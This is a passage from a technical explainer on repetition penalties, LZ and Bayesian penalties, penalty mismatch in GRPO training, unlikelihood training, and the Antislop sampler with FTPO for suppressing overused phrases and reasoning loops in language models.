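The practical damage is clearest in structured output such as JSON, a data format that repeats the same braces, quotation marks and commas. Hollows had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write JSON to match 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3. Many of the valid outputs at θ = 1.3 came from specifications that required almost no content.

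The collapse is sudden because a small increase in θ makes the correct token much less likely relative to tokens that haven't appeared yet. If the correct token is a comma with a logit of 20, θ = 1.1 lowers the logit by 1.8, and θ = 1.3 lowers it by 4.6. To become more likely than the comma, a wrong token that hasn't appeared yet must have been at least a sixth as likely originally when θ = 1.1, but only a hundredth as likely when θ = 1.3.

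At the lower setting, θ = 1.1, the same model's success rate on the coding test HumanEval fell from 59% to 47%. Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, uses this value by default. The penalty also produced mostly invalid JSON in two other widely used engines, with only 24% valid in vLLM at θ = 1.3 and 29% in llama.cpp. The share of valid JSON was lower still, at 12%, with llama.cpp's default of penalising only the last 64 tokens, which in JSON include many of the marks that the format needs next. A survey of source code found the same formula in twelve more engines.

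Hollows says the presence and frequency penalties avoid both problems. Both do avoid the offset problem, but the frequency penalty probably still causes trouble with JSON. At a setting of 0.3, it subtracts 12 from the logit of a comma that has already appeared 40 times, far more than the 4.6 in the example.

Converting logits to log-probabilities before applying the repetition penalty removes the offset problem. All log-probabilities are zero or negative, so every penalised token follows the same rule, and its probability P becomes P^θ before rescaling. However, the penalty hardly affects tokens with probabilities near 1, and tokens in an established loop are usually in that range. With θ = 1.3, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.41, but 0.999 becomes 0.9987. On four of seven models, no value of θ up to 10 reduced repetition as much as the ordinary formula does at 1.15.

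### Penalising what a compressor could predict

All the penalties so far except n-gram blocking treat a comma in a list and a comma in a loop alike, because they look at single tokens. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, borrowed a better test from LZ77, the compression algorithm at the core of gzip. The LZ penalty calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text, and raises the logits of tokens that would add more:

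z′ = z + α · Δ

| Next token | Δ, in bits |
|---|---|
| Absent from the last 512 tokens | log₂ V |
| Last appeared δ tokens back | log₂ δ |
| Continues a copy of length l, whose original lies d tokens back | log₂( 1 + (d − l − 1) / (l · d) ) − 1 |

V is the vocabulary size. With V = 128,000, the first line gives about 17 bits, while a token that continues a long copy gets about −1 bit. The recommended α of 0.15 makes a token last used 256 tokens ago about 4 times less likely relative to an unused one, a token last used 8 tokens ago about 8 times less likely, and the next token of a 20-token copy about 15 times less likely. The penalty weakens with distance, so a common word doesn't become steadily less likely over a long answer.

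Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models answered AIME mathematics problems and difficult science questions from GPQA, with a limit of 24,000 tokens and temperatures down to 0. The LZ penalty nearly eliminated loops without lowering accuracy. Up to about 4% of low-temperature answers still looped with the repetition penalty at its best setting.

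The frequency penalty did much worse, even at small values. In one trace at a setting of 0.3, QwQ-32B repeated a token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another and repeated that. The LZ penalty slowed generation by 0.55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.03% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

A factor of 15 is too small to end an established loop, because a token with a probability of 0.999 would still have about 0.985. The LZ penalty presumably works by making the first few copies less likely, before self-reinforcement builds up. It can also miss a loop whose repeated passage is much longer than 512 tokens, because the previous copy has left the window by the time the next one starts. The tests did not cover code or JSON, and Ginart and colleagues expect trouble with requests for deliberate repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times.

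Fan, Ma and Li, in *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026), propose setting a token's penalty by comparing its count with the count expected from ordinary text. If a token expected once in 100 tokens had appeared 10 times, its probability would be multiplied by 0.23, while a common word appearing at its usual rate would keep its probability. To test this, they deliberately overtrained one 1.5-billion-parameter model until its output collapsed, then continued training with and without the penalty. The share of repeated word pairs was 7.3% without the penalty and zero with its strongest version. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is thin because the test used only four prompts and one random seed, and didn't compare the method with the standard penalties or directly measure writing quality.

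### The weights still prefer the phrase

Penalties applied during generation don't change the model's weights, so the habit returns as soon as the penalty is off. The same is true of OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to mention goblins.

The standard penalties don't reduce phrases that recur across answers, even while they are on. Like an n-gram penalty in the reward, they count only tokens in the current text. Raising the penalty can stop a model from using "Picture a lighthouse" twice in one answer, but not from using it once in each of a thousand answers.

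### Using a penalty while sampling for reinforcement learning

A developer may also want to use a repetition penalty during training if the policy keeps looping, because loops that run to the length limit waste computing time and can hold up a whole batch. For this reason, Mighten (2025), in *Allow user customization of repetition_penalty to avoid watchdog timeout during GRPO rollout*, proposed adding the setting to the training program verl, with the penalty off by default.

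Swift's software guide *Training-Inference-Mismatch* explains that GRPO assumes the responses come from the policy being trained. A penalty during generation breaks this assumption, because the sampler draws from altered probabilities while the update usually calculates probabilities from the weights alone.

Suppose the policy gives each token of a ten-token loop a probability of 0.95, and a penalty lowers this to 0.60. The penalty then cuts the chance of another full copy of the loop from about 60% to about 0.6%. The training batch contains hardly any long loops, so the reward does little to make them less likely. Measured repetition may be low during training while the policy still gives loops a high probability, and they reappear when users run the model without the penalty.

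The weights could also adapt to the penalty. If the penalty keeps suppressing necessary commas, responses that keep their commas will earn higher rewards, and training will raise the comma's logit until the model writes them despite the penalty. Without the penalty, the model would then be too likely to write commas. This follows from how the update works, but measuring the size of the effect would require an experiment.

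GRPO's probability ratio doesn't correct the mismatch. The ratio compares the current policy with the policy from before the latest updates (*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, 2026). If the program computes both policies' probabilities without the penalty, the ratio starts at 1 however much the penalty has changed the samples.

A separate weight can correct for the sampler. Researchers developed it for a smaller mismatch, described in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*: the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can give noticeably different probabilities even with the same weights. *SciWalker* (2026), which trains models on scientific programming problems, multiplies each token's loss by

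min( 2, policy's probability / sampler's probability )

In the loop example, a looping token gets a weight of 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58, and a token that leaves the loop gets 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. The cap of 2 keeps a few rare tokens from dominating the update, but it only partly corrects large mismatches. The program also has to record the probabilities the sampler actually used. *vLLM V0 to V1* describes a training system that expected these probabilities but had an obvious error in its ratios until its developers changed a vLLM setting.

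Reweighting cannot correct for n-gram blocking, because blocking gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, so they never appear in the samples. A penalty in the reward avoids this problem because it does not change the sampling procedure.

### Unlikelihood training

Changing the weights directly is the alternative to correcting every answer as the model writes it. Welleck and colleagues proposed an early version, unlikelihood training, in 2019. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared:

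loss = −log P(correct token) − α · Σ log( 1 − P(c) ), summed over earlier tokens c other than the correct one

A repeated token with a probability of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3. Excluding the correct token avoids penalizing repetition that appears in the training text. Later work extended the method to chatbots, penalizing particular tokens or n-grams.

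In the comparison with DITTO, which trains on pasted sentences, unlikelihood training removed more repetition but produced text that often ignored the prompt. Fan and colleagues say a model can also evade this kind of loss by switching to rare words, but they publish no figures. Like the standard penalties, unlikelihood training doesn't target recurring phrases.

### Finding overused phrases and backing out of them

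In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) first list the phrases a model overuses. They have the model write 2,000 stories from Reddit prompts, then rank its phrases by how much more often they appear than in human writing. Google's Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" 85,513 times more often than human writers did, and the sequence "heart hammered ribs" (with common function words removed) 1,192 times more often.

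Models from different developers overuse many of the same phrases. In a separate comparison of 67 models, "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of them, and "voice barely whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word sequences for 68.7%.

The simplest use of such a list is a token ban, which gives the first token of each phrase a probability of almost zero. If a tokeniser splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word also bans "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. With thousands of phrases on the list, the model loses much of its vocabulary.

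The Antislop sampler waits until the model has written a whole banned phrase. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again:

P_new = P_old · 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1

Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. At one point in the essay, "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "mural", has 0.0005. The sampler lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099. It also discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, which removes "mural", so the model still writes "tapestry". At s = 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when a prompt explicitly asked for them. It can also match sentence patterns, and it removed every "It's not X, it's Y" construction from the output of a small Qwen model.

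Paech and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 stories written by Gemma-3-12B and rated by GPT-5. At full strength, the sampler removed all the listed phrases, and the ratings rose slightly. Token bans badly damaged the writing when 2,000 phrases were banned. With 8,000 banned, the rating fell to 28 out of 100, compared with 67.8 for the unmodified model.

The sampler's main drawback is that it is slow, since it may go back hundreds of times in one story. In the worst cases, a version that checks text in chunks produced 69% less output per second with 1,000 phrases and 96% less with 8,000. Few companies would accept a slowdown close to that in a public chatbot.

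### Training on a single token

Each time the sampler goes back, it also produces a training example. If a story has reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model continues with "Elara", then "Elara" is the rejected token, and plausible alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya" are the chosen ones. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the model on that one position. For each chosen token, let g be its logit minus the rejected token's. The main part of the loss is the weighted average of

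log( 1 + e^(m − g) )

over the chosen tokens. The weight shrinks as g grows and reaches zero when g equals the margin m. At the default m of 2, training stops pushing once a chosen token is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. Two further terms penalise squared changes in the logits relative to the original model. One gives the chosen and rejected tokens some freedom to move, and the other holds the rest of the vocabulary in place.

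The next table compares FTPO with DPO trained on the same examples. Suppression is the fall in the frequency of listed phrases, and the long-story score comes from a test of about 30,000 tokens per story:

| Gemma-3-12B | Suppression | Writing quality | Long stories | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
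| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO clearly did better than DPO here. The claim that it maintains or improves other abilities is slightly overstated, because the version trained against 2,000 phrases lost 3.1 points on MMLU and 3.8 on long stories. The version trained against 8,000 phrases lost nothing on either, so some of that loss is probably variation between training runs.

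DPO's poor writing scores also depend on its settings. When constrained much more strongly to stay close to the original model, DPO lost less than 1% in quality after training against a list of 1,000 phrases, but it achieved only 74.7% suppression, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

On two other models, with lists of 1,000 phrases, FTPO changed MMLU and GSM8K scores by less than one point. It suppressed 89.5% of the phrases in Mistral-Small but only 66.4% in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained only Llama's output layer because the model started to repeat itself and degrade when they trained more of it.

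The safeguards in the loss were essential. When Paech and colleagues effectively removed the margin, Gemma's writing score fell to 19.6 and its output became a single word repeated over and over. Removing the penalty on changes to the chosen and rejected tokens lowered the score to 39.7.

A suppression figure covers only the phrases on the list, and the model may start overusing others. The researchers' software runs a second round by default to catch phrases that emerge after the first ban. The vocabulary of the trained Gemma models stayed about as varied as before, which is evidence against wholesale substitution of new stock phrases for the banned ones. One of these models also had a profile of overused words closer to those of human authors than any other model tested. However, no human readers rated the stories, and the tests of suppression used only creative writing. A list for legal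 or medical answers would need a human baseline from the same field.

### The same method applied to loops

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts FTPO to loops in reasoning models. The company had a model answer hard mathematics and coding prompts, then searched the answers for passages that repeated at least four times over at least 60 characters. The rejected token is the first token of the first repeat, where the model could still have continued differently. Loops often started with "the", "So", "Alternatively" or "Wait". Because these words are often useful, the company limited how many training examples target each one.

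The looping rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, and Liquid AI attributes this entirely to answers no longer getting stuck in loops. For the company's own model, generating the examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one or two hours on one GPU.

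Liquid AI usually stopped training when the chosen tokens beat the rejected one in 35% of examples, compared with 85% in the main Antislop experiments, because longer training often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops elsewhere, so the company sometimes repeats the process.

Neither version of FTPO changes the reward. If a developer uses FTPO to make a phrase rare and then resumes reinforcement learning with a reward model that scores the phrase highly, it can become common again. It is therefore safer to apply FTPO after the last round of reinforcement learning, or to correct the reward first.
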